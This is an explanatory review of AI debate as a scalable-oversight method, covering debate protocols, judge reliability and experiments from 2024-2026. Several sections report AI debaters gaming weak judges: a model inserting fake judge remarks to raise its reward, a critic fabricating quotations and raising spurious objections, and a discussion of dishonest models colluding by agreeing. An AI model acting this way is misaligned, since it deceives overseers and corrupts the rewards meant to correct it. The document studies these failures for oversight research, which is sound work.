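*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the second debater find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. If she is right about the direction, she earns more the further off Bob was. Suppose she has hidden one error among 100 sub-claims and neither debater knows where it is. Bob can still express his suspicion by giving each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which leaves Alice little to correct.

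This protects better against dishonest arguments than it rewards honest ones. If small errors in the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion, Alice may lose even when she is right. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of robustness after three of the researchers found that the original had led to an error in the main theorem.

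The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have also published a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, set it out as follows:

1. Everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be, and a number of levels, d.
2. Alice answers the original question yes or no.
3. She breaks her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to the answer she gave, or she loses.
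4. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
5. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, and Alice must defend her answer to it by breaking it down in the same way.
6. After d levels, the judge answers the one remaining claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her, and Bob wins if not.

Suppose the report makes a claim about interest rates, and everyone has agreed to accept it if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over 1/4, of picking one she is wrong about. He doesn't need to know which papers those are, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the errors well.

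Now suppose Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error among the 50 would overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under a limit of ρ = 4, Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses without anyone checking a paper.

The same idea works for other rules for combining sub-claims. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has total weight at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, called the fractional block sensitivity, and objects if the sum is above ρ. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. When Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would overturn it, so those answers have total weight at least 1. Bob therefore draws one of them with probability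 at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each has weight 1/17, for a sum of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each has weight 1, for a sum of 50.

A paper is too much for the judge to check, so the debate has to break it into smaller claims. Suppose that the soundness of each paper depends on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more. At every level the majority decides, and Alice says that two thirds of the claims are true. With three levels, a full check would cover 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. To catch a lie, Bob must draw a false claim at each level, which happens with a probability of at least (1/4)³ = 1/64 per run of the debate. After about 190 runs, the judge has answered about 190 small questions instead of 970,299, and the chance that Alice's lie has gone uncaught is at most (63/64)¹⁹⁰, or about 5%.

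The savings depend on how much error each level tolerates:

| What Alice claims at each level | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 17 | at least 1/64 | about 190 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 1 | at least 1/125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 hold, and all must | 1 | at least 1/970,299 | about 2.9 million |

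In the last row, random checking takes more work than reading everything once, because some draws repeat. Using many levels also takes a lot of work. Six levels would need about 12,000 runs, even with two-thirds support throughout.

Li and colleagues proved that no other method can do much better if all it can do with human judgement is ask questions. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, and no question appearing twice at the bottom, any method needs at least 58 answers from the judge to be right 95% of the time. Their guarantee also holds for every individual question, not only on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. However, Bob's part is so mechanical that it doesn't use what he knows about economics. Li and colleagues leave open whether another protocol could use that knowledge to get around the limit, for example by doing more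 with human judgement than asking questions.

### The judge as a yes-or-no oracle

In this theory the judge is an oracle, a function that gives a fixed yes or no to every question, so a lie is any claim the oracle would reject. Irving states the underlying assumption that people would reach a safe answer if they could carry out the whole evaluation, and that debate only saves them the work. AISI lists reasons to doubt this, including judges' limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs and moral blind spots. For example, if judges trust any paper from a famous university, repeating the debate won't correct them.

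Occasional mistakes by the judge also matter, because a lying debater may lose only a few runs. Suppose Alice is honest, but the judge wrongly rejects one in 50 of the small claims at the bottom. She will lose about four of the 190 runs, while a lying Alice facing a perfect judge may lose only three. To tell them apart, the judge would have to be wrong much less often than once in 64 claims, which is close to the 99% confidence that Barnes and Christiano thought unreasonable. A judge may be that accurate when checking a number in a table, but this is harder when the claim is that a study's method was appropriate.

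Wrong verdicts can do still more damage in training. In ordinary online learning, where a model sees the correct answer after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that for some problems learned through debate, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a reliable judge.

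### When one error can sink the answer

Random checking suits literature reviews because many papers bear on the same point. It often suits plans less well, because a single unmet condition can make a plan fail. A plan to reopen a railway line, for example, fails if the operator can't get the land, the money or the permit. Three such conditions are within a limit of 4, but a plan with 99 essential steps is in the last row of the table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating mathematical sub-claims separately, by requiring proofs in a language such as Lean that a computer can check. That would help with an engineering calculation in the railway plan but not with whether the landowners will sell.

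Reports often mix the two structures. The claim about interest rates may rest on 66 papers, while one invented dataset can make a single paper worthless. The majority rule in the worked example was realistic for the papers but not for the claims inside them. If all 99 claims in a paper had to hold, the chance of finding a false one by drawing a single claim could be as low as 1/99, instead of 1/4.

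The sensitivity limit also works against Alice when the evidence is almost evenly split. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim and she honestly says so, she loses. Li and colleagues defend this, arguing that when each piece of evidence depends on fuzzy human judgement, readers should distrust any conclusion that would change if one piece were judged differently. A user who wanted to know the state of the research might still be happy to hear "about half". Alice could claim that instead, and the wider the range she allows for "about", the more errors the claim can tolerate.

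*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats both robustness and reliable human judgement as assumptions a developer must make before using debate to argue that a system is safe. The protocol's third assumption, that everyone agrees on how to combine the sub-claims, is the hardest to meet for open-ended work.

### Disputes about the combining rule

Suppose Bob agrees with Alice that 66 of the papers are sound and support the claim, and that the other 33 are sound and oppose it. But he thinks the 33 used much better data and should count three times as much, so by his count the claim loses 99 to 66. More runs won't catch Alice in a lie, because she hasn't told one. Bob can only object that the conclusion is too sensitive or draw a sub-claim, and neither move lets him challenge the majority rule. Li and colleagues let the rule reject a breakdown that doesn't settle the question,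 but the parties have to agree on that test in advance too.

Bob can raise this under Barnes and Christiano's extra question about which answer the claims support. The debaters can then argue about how much weight the papers deserve, and some of those disputes are about facts. The judge can check whether the 33 papers have samples ten times larger than the 66. If Bob says that central banks funded most of the 66, the judge can check that too, and the debaters can look at whether such papers tend to report larger effects.

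Other disputes come down to a value judgment. Alice and Bob may agree on how many jobs the policy saved and how much it raised house prices, and still disagree about whether it was worth it. They can break that question down as far as they like, but the judge eventually has to decide how much a job matters compared with an affordable house, and another judge could decide differently without being wrong. The mathematics still works, since an oracle can have any opinions, but it guarantees only that the debate will reach that particular judge's conclusion.

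Debaters could at least report how much the answer depends on the rule. In the dispute over the papers, Alice's side wins as long as each of the 33 counts for less than twice as much as each of the 66. A judge who can't say exactly how much better the data is may still be confident that it isn't twice as good. This extends the sensitivity check from the sub-claims to the weights. It would not settle how to weigh jobs against house prices, but it would show readers with different priorities where their conclusions diverge.

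### A winning strategy that training may not find

Even with a good breakdown and a reliable judge, the debaters have to learn to debate well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that they may be unable to find an honest winning strategy even when one exists. During training they see the verdict on the arguments they tried, but never the correct answer. Suppose a proposer starts with a wrong answer and a poor argument, and the responder's reply happens not to refute it. The proposer wins, so training gives it no push to try anything else. In one example from the paper, this happens a quarter of the time, and the proposer then repeats the wrong answer in every later round.

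Training the responder to avoid losing rounds it could have won fixes that example but not every one. In another example, opposed debaters trained this way can still be wrong half the time, however long they continue, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The researchers built these examples to show that such failures are possible, so the examples are little evidence of how common the failures are. The cooperating debaters also share the goal of finding the right answer, which a developer overseeing an untrusted model can't assume.

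Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train the prover-estimator version on questions about long reading passages. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities close to 50%, although it could read the passage. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training changes a model. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and their debates were shallow. Models that can't yet break a claim into relevant parts would fail under any incentives, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether stronger models could learn the game.

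## Experiments with answers the models wrote themselves

In 2026 several teams ran debates about answers the models had written themselves, instead of two answers taken from a test. One team trained a far more capable model than Guan and Hou's to debate, and its answers improved, though the problems still came with an answer key.

### Two-answer experiments up to 2024

The older experiments explain why later teams changed the format. In the first ones with text, in 2022, human debaters gave one or two speeches each, and judges did not become significantly more accurate, according to Kenton and colleagues. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) then found a clear benefit in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions from QuALITY, the reading test on stories that only the debaters could read.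 In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

The judges' mistakes suggest why skill matters. In 46% of the errors after debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, a mistake that a better debater would make less often. In 52% of the errors after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, and a better consultant would do this more often.

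In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got good results from AI debaters on the same reading test. They had the models draft several arguments and kept the most persuasive. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% when they had neither a debate nor the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that judges become more accurate when models train to win such debates.

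Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study then tested debate where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. It used 128 questions from each of nine tests, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater in the main experiments and mostly weaker models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every test. They did clearly better with debate than alone only when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, and even then, they did better still by reading the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, debate helped a little or not at all. Debaters can easily help a judge who can't see the text by quoting the relevant passage, but this doesn't help a judge who has all the material and doesn't understand it.

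In the study's open versions, where a model argued for the answer it preferred, the judge believed a lone consultant equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. But the opponent had to object even when the first debater was right, and the test, not the models, supplied both answers.

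### A critic for the model's own answer

In a proposer-critic debate about the shopkeeper's payroll program, a second model would either endorse the program or explain what is wrong with it before the judge decides. Elasky and colleagues tested such debates in May 2026 on 976 programming-contest problems and on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out from examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They compared the debates with consultancies in which the proposer defended its own answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added three sets of hard mathematics problems.

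The proposers were right more often than not, so a judge could score above 50% on accuracy by approving every answer. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which is the average of a score for correct answers and a score for wrong answers. The score for correct answers is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were correct and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge approved. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge who approves every answer is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because the score for wrong answers is zero.

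In the May experiments, debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no effect in the other two. The 7 comes from repeating one of the three with a simpler prompt, which halved its gain from 14 points. With mathematics added, debate helped in five of eight cases:

| Problems | Debater / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer alone |
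|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
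| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The last column shows how well the judge did with the proposer's answer alone. In mathematics, every judge did worse with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer, than with the answer alone, so consultancy was a weak baseline. With debate, the gpt-oss pair gained six points over consultancy but nothing over the answer alone. The three large gains on puzzles and programming hold against either baseline.

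Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. In the three successful pairings of May, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected correct answers about equally often after either. If the verdicts will be used as rewards, approving wrong answers is the more useful error to fix, because it teaches a model to repeat bad work.

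A commenter on the update, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 itself favours debate. If half the answers are correct, a judge who approves answers at random scores 0.5 when approving half of them but only about 0.4 when approving 90%. Consultancy makes judges approve more answers, so it would score worse for that reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect explained only about one of the 14 points that the larger Qwen pair gained on programming. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful cases, though by a smaller 2.5 to 10.9 points.

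### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairings to whether the critic gave the judge a "usable advantage". For that, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairings of May, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. Judges in the successful pairings worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

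Models found it easier to check an answer than to produce one in every pairing, including the two in which debate failed, so this difference alone doesn't explain when debate works.

Even the successful judges may not have checked very much. The rates above come only from verdicts that were correct. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic, and in the June update Elasky and colleagues call the judge's behaviour "likely just rubber stamping". The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop may be because the questions critics get wrong are harder.

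A judge that copies the critic is safe only while the critic is honest. Nobody had trained these critics to win, and they were free to agree, so they had little incentive to mislead. The commenter said this made the set-up more "a scaffolded grader" than an adversarial debate. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it read past the critic's first message.

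Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both conditions before relying on debate. They caution that five pairings is a small sample. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which one matters, or whether both are just signs of a more capable pair of models. Testing whether the critic beats the judge also requires an answer key, so a developer could do it on programming problems but not on plans for reopening a railway line.

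### Training a model against its judge

A critic has a reason to mislead once training rewards it for winning. In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues reported training a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both sides of a debate. The model solved a competition mathematics problem as Alice, then wrote a short critique of the solution as Bob. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes were for Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge did not change during training, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure progress.

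The researchers compared debate training with two other ways of training the same model. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when a weak judge rewarded her solutions without hearing from a critic, and at 74.7% when the judge also heard from Bob. It reached 77.3% when the rewards came from the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the answer key.

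Two points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability would be valuable for work without an answer key, because a developer training a model to write policy reports can't see when the reports start getting worse and stop training at that point.

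Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. Matches between earlier and later versions of the model suggest that neither Alice nor Bob improved much after that. Kenton and colleagues don't know why progress stopped short of the 77.3%, but a side experiment may help explain it. They used the answer key to train Bob to classify solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do so accurately. He learned only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So a critic may recognise a mistake and still fail to convince a weak judge of it.

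Training did not make Bob honest. Early on he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. In preliminary runs with no word limit, his critiques grew long, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will usually learn to exploit their judge unless the rules restrict them, and they cite a similar experiment on easier problems in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

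Both behaviours would be harder to limit outside mathematics. A critic of a hundred-page report may need more than 150 words to explain one subtle error. Quibbles about wording rarely won Bob a majority of the votes, because competition problems have a definite meaning. But the question of whether quantitative easing "worked" can be read in more than one way, so the judge couldn't dismiss an objection to its wording as a trick.

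Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which they prevented from reasoning privately and limited to 50 words. With this judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and her answers more accurate, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. In another test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one merely told to.

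It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and favouring those that a weaker judge rated highest. This made the chosen answers to programming problems less accurate. Showing the judge a critique of each answer prevented the decline, but favouring the most damaging critiques did not clearly help further. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic was no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the model that gives the answers.

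The two findings may be compatible. Choosing among 10 or 20 samples puts much less pressure on a judge than full training, in which Alice can find a trick that works on every question. Arcadia Alignment's main results also rest on only 28 questions, and its judge had to answer without reasoning first. In its experiments, replies to the critic improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

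### Letting the models change their answers

In all these debates, the proposer had to stand by its answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let both models change theirs. They used three sets of expert-level questions, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The questions were multiple-choice, but nobody assigned the models a side. Two models answered each question separately, and the researchers kept the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one was right.

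In the debate version, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each model read the other's argument, looked for the crux (the premise or step on which they differed), and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when the models agreed or after five turns. In both versions, a weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, read the exchange and gave the final answer. This answer was correct 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate.

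| What the judge read | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| A disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| No judge: the better model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did badly here, since a judge choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50%. Judges did better when the models made their cases separately, without replying to each other. Most of the advantage of disagreement resolution comes from one pair of models. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, separate arguments worked better than disagreement resolution. On average, taking the first answer of the better model in each pair would have beaten every method, although someone without an answer key might not know which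 model that was.

The judge also rarely had to settle a disagreement. Jiang and colleagues express its accuracy roughly as P(both models end on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q, where q is the chance that the judge then picks the right side. The models still disagreed at the end in only 12 of the 619 cases tallied with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the other 607, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times. Most of the remaining errors must therefore be cases where both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps". GPT-4o was especially easy to sway. It switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, and in 36% it gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

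The protocol therefore relies on the models' honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. They argue that a dishonest model would undermine debate just as badly, but this is doubtful because debate gives each side a reason to expose the other's lies. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model only has to persuade its partner, because the judge will then almost certainly approve. Two dishonest models could simply agree with each other, which is why Irving and colleagues warned against rewarding agreement.

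Including only cases where exactly one model starts with the right answer also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. When both models start with the same wrong answer, they have nothing to debate, and two models trained on similar data may often make the same mistake. When they start with different wrong answers and then agree on one, their agreement can make it look well tested. A developer could not filter out either case without already knowing the right answer.

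Disagreement resolution may still be useful as a first step between models that a developer has other reasons to trust. But its advantage depended on having a weak judge. With two stronger judges, debate beat it by 2.8 and 3.7 points. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) likewise found that judges with more general ability did better in two-answer debates. People may also respond differently from the weak models that judged these experiments. Carro and colleagues found that human judges corrected their initial judgements through debate, but weaker AI models did not.

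### What an answer key cannot measure

The experiments of 2026 show that debate can help a weak judge assess an answer that nobody supplied in advance. In nearly all of them, the judge had to decide whether the answer was correct. In Kenton and colleagues' training study, a solution counted as correct if its final number was right, even if the reasoning was faulty. This also made the judge's work harder, because a judge who spotted a flaw in Alice's reasoning still had to work out whether her answer happened to be right. Someone who asks for a report on quantitative easing cares more about the reasoning, because a sound conclusion is of little use if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

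Answer keys can be wrong even in programming. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several sets of problems because too many of the labels were unreliable. In one of these sets, BigCodeBench, the debates exposed places where the automatic tests did not match the written instructions, and the researchers used these mismatches to build a corrected version. They could do this because they had the instructions to check the tests against.

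Two small experiments that failed are relevant to questions with many answers of varying quality. Elasky and colleagues tried having two proposers each write a solution, but gave up early because the judge scored each debater only on its own answer, so the debaters had no reason to engage with each other. Kenton and colleagues tried training a model by showing the judge two of its solutions and asking which was better. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Neither trial tested a debate like the one about vacations, but the second suggests that comparing two answers doesn't prevent exploitation if the judge prefers answers for the wrong reasons.

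In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael gives "some big report on public policy" as an example of work that people will need help to assess. Elasky and colleagues think a critic could help with such work by pointing out a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a contradiction between two sections of a document, but they have not tested this. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also address the limits of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Kenton and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to value judgements or to questions where it is unclear what counts as correct. They expect that a judge without an objective standard will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

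For long answers, Elasky and colleagues suggest grading with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A rubric for a report on assisted dying could award points for accurately describing the law in other countries and citing real studies. It could also award points for giving proper weight to a patient's wishes and to the risk of pressure from relatives, but its writer would first have to decide what the proper weight is.

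## Judging a debate when people disagree about the answer

Experiments on disputed facts can measure whether debate corrects judges who start out wrong, but experiments on questions of value need another definition of success. For example, people disagree about whether cloth masks filter viruses as well as surgical ones. Laboratory tests can answer that question, so an experimenter can write an answer key and count how many judges are right. People also disagree about whether the law should permit assisted dying, but no test can show whether it should.

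### Belief bias

Suppose someone argues that all flowers need water, that roses need water, and that roses are therefore flowers. The argument is invalid, since dogs also need water and are not flowers, but it is easy to accept because roses are flowers. Accepting a bad argument because one believes its conclusion is called belief bias, which also leads people to reject sound arguments whose conclusions they dislike.

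Debate depends on the truthful side having an advantage with the judge, but belief bias favors whichever side the judge already agreed with. Running more debates doesn't correct this bias because it pushes every verdict in the same direction, whereas careless mistakes fall on both sides and tend to average out. Training on these verdicts teaches the model to say what its judges already think. A debater may also learn to steer the argument towards the one sub-claim on which the judge is prejudiced.

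Judges can also have prior beliefs about the AI. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers answers that GPT-4 had written to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. After researching the answers online, the freelancers were more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard questions with help from an older model. Those who also read one argument for each side were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answers. Neither experiment tested a debate of several rounds, but both suggest that a judge who knows a capable model's own answer may find it hard to reject that answer.

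### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong beliefs about COVID-19. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges had mainstream views on the disease and half had sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then had three rounds with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions, and answered again. In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides, while in a consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. The model had sources to cite in both. After discarding poor-quality sessions, Rahman and colleagues had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

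| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, but its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer in 39.5% of sessions, and sceptics did in 60.9%.

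Debate protected correct beliefs better than it corrected firmly held false ones, where belief bias is most dangerous. Judges who started with the right answer and were at least 70% confident in it gave it up in 13.1% of debates and 26.7% of consultancies. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence but only 33.3% of those with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence group, though the difference from debate could also be due to chance.

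The experiment is also a weaker test of belief bias than its design suggests. Sceptics were initially only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges, so a person's general view of the disease was a poor predictor of whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. For example, someone who trusts masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

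Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with AI judges. GPT-4o without special instructions was right after 69.8% of debates, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. Next, the researchers gave it personas that matched the human judges' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters could read the persona and adapt their arguments to it.

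It is unclear why telling a model to be a particular person, especially a sceptical one, should make it judge facts better. The personas didn't do this by making the model judge more like the people they described. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges' verdicts 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. The result supports using personas in prompts to try to improve accuracy, but doesn't show that the model can stand in for a person with those beliefs.

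### Whether model judges correct themselves

In a 2026 study of little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues looked more directly at judges who start out wrong. They arranged for about half the judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. For instance, a person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably pick the wrong statement about how the United States regulated them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged only one debate.

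The human judges' rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, and consultancy produced no such gain (51.25% before and 48.75% after). Other judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections carry over to related beliefs, but the result was too close to chance to establish that.

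The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. If debate had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4, a change as large as the one in the table would still occur in about 7% of such experiments (p = 0.068). Even after its fall, Claude was far more accurate than the human judges. Most of these models had probably learned the facts in training, so debate could do little to raise their accuracy and had more room to lower it. The human judges knew less beforehand and gained more from the debates.

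Carro and colleagues told half of the models to hold the false general belief so that they would start out wrong. Among judges with the false belief, Claude's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction.

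Judges with assigned beliefs ended up close to human accuracy in the 2026 study, while Rahman and colleagues' judges with personas beat the human judges. The two studies assigned very different kinds of belief. A persona who doubts vaccines can still be right about most of the 121 claims, as the human sceptics were. The 2026 study used false beliefs chosen because they made a particular wrong answer likely. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference in results depends on how strongly an assigned belief overrides the model's existing knowledge.

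The studies also measured different things. Rahman and colleagues' 78.5% is accuracy after a debate, so it can't be used to work out how many judges the debate corrected. The findings are compatible for GPT-4o, which judged with assigned beliefs in both studies and whose accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% in the 2026 study. The only real disagreement is over whether debate works better than consultancy. It did with every judge that Rahman and colleagues tried, but not with Claude Sonnet 4, the only AI judge for which Carro and colleagues compared the two, so a developer would have to test the judge it planned to use.

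Panels of judges helped people more than models. When Carro and colleagues pooled human verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion did some harm. A judge who was alone in believing the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in believing the false one switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

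### Debates about values

When people disagree about values, a judge that always picks a winner may be too decisive. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this at Meta with questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where records of human answers existed, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

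Five models received the same questions in different roles. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it compared two short texts, one for each side, or scored each text separately, and could declare a tie. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third chose a winner or declared a tie.

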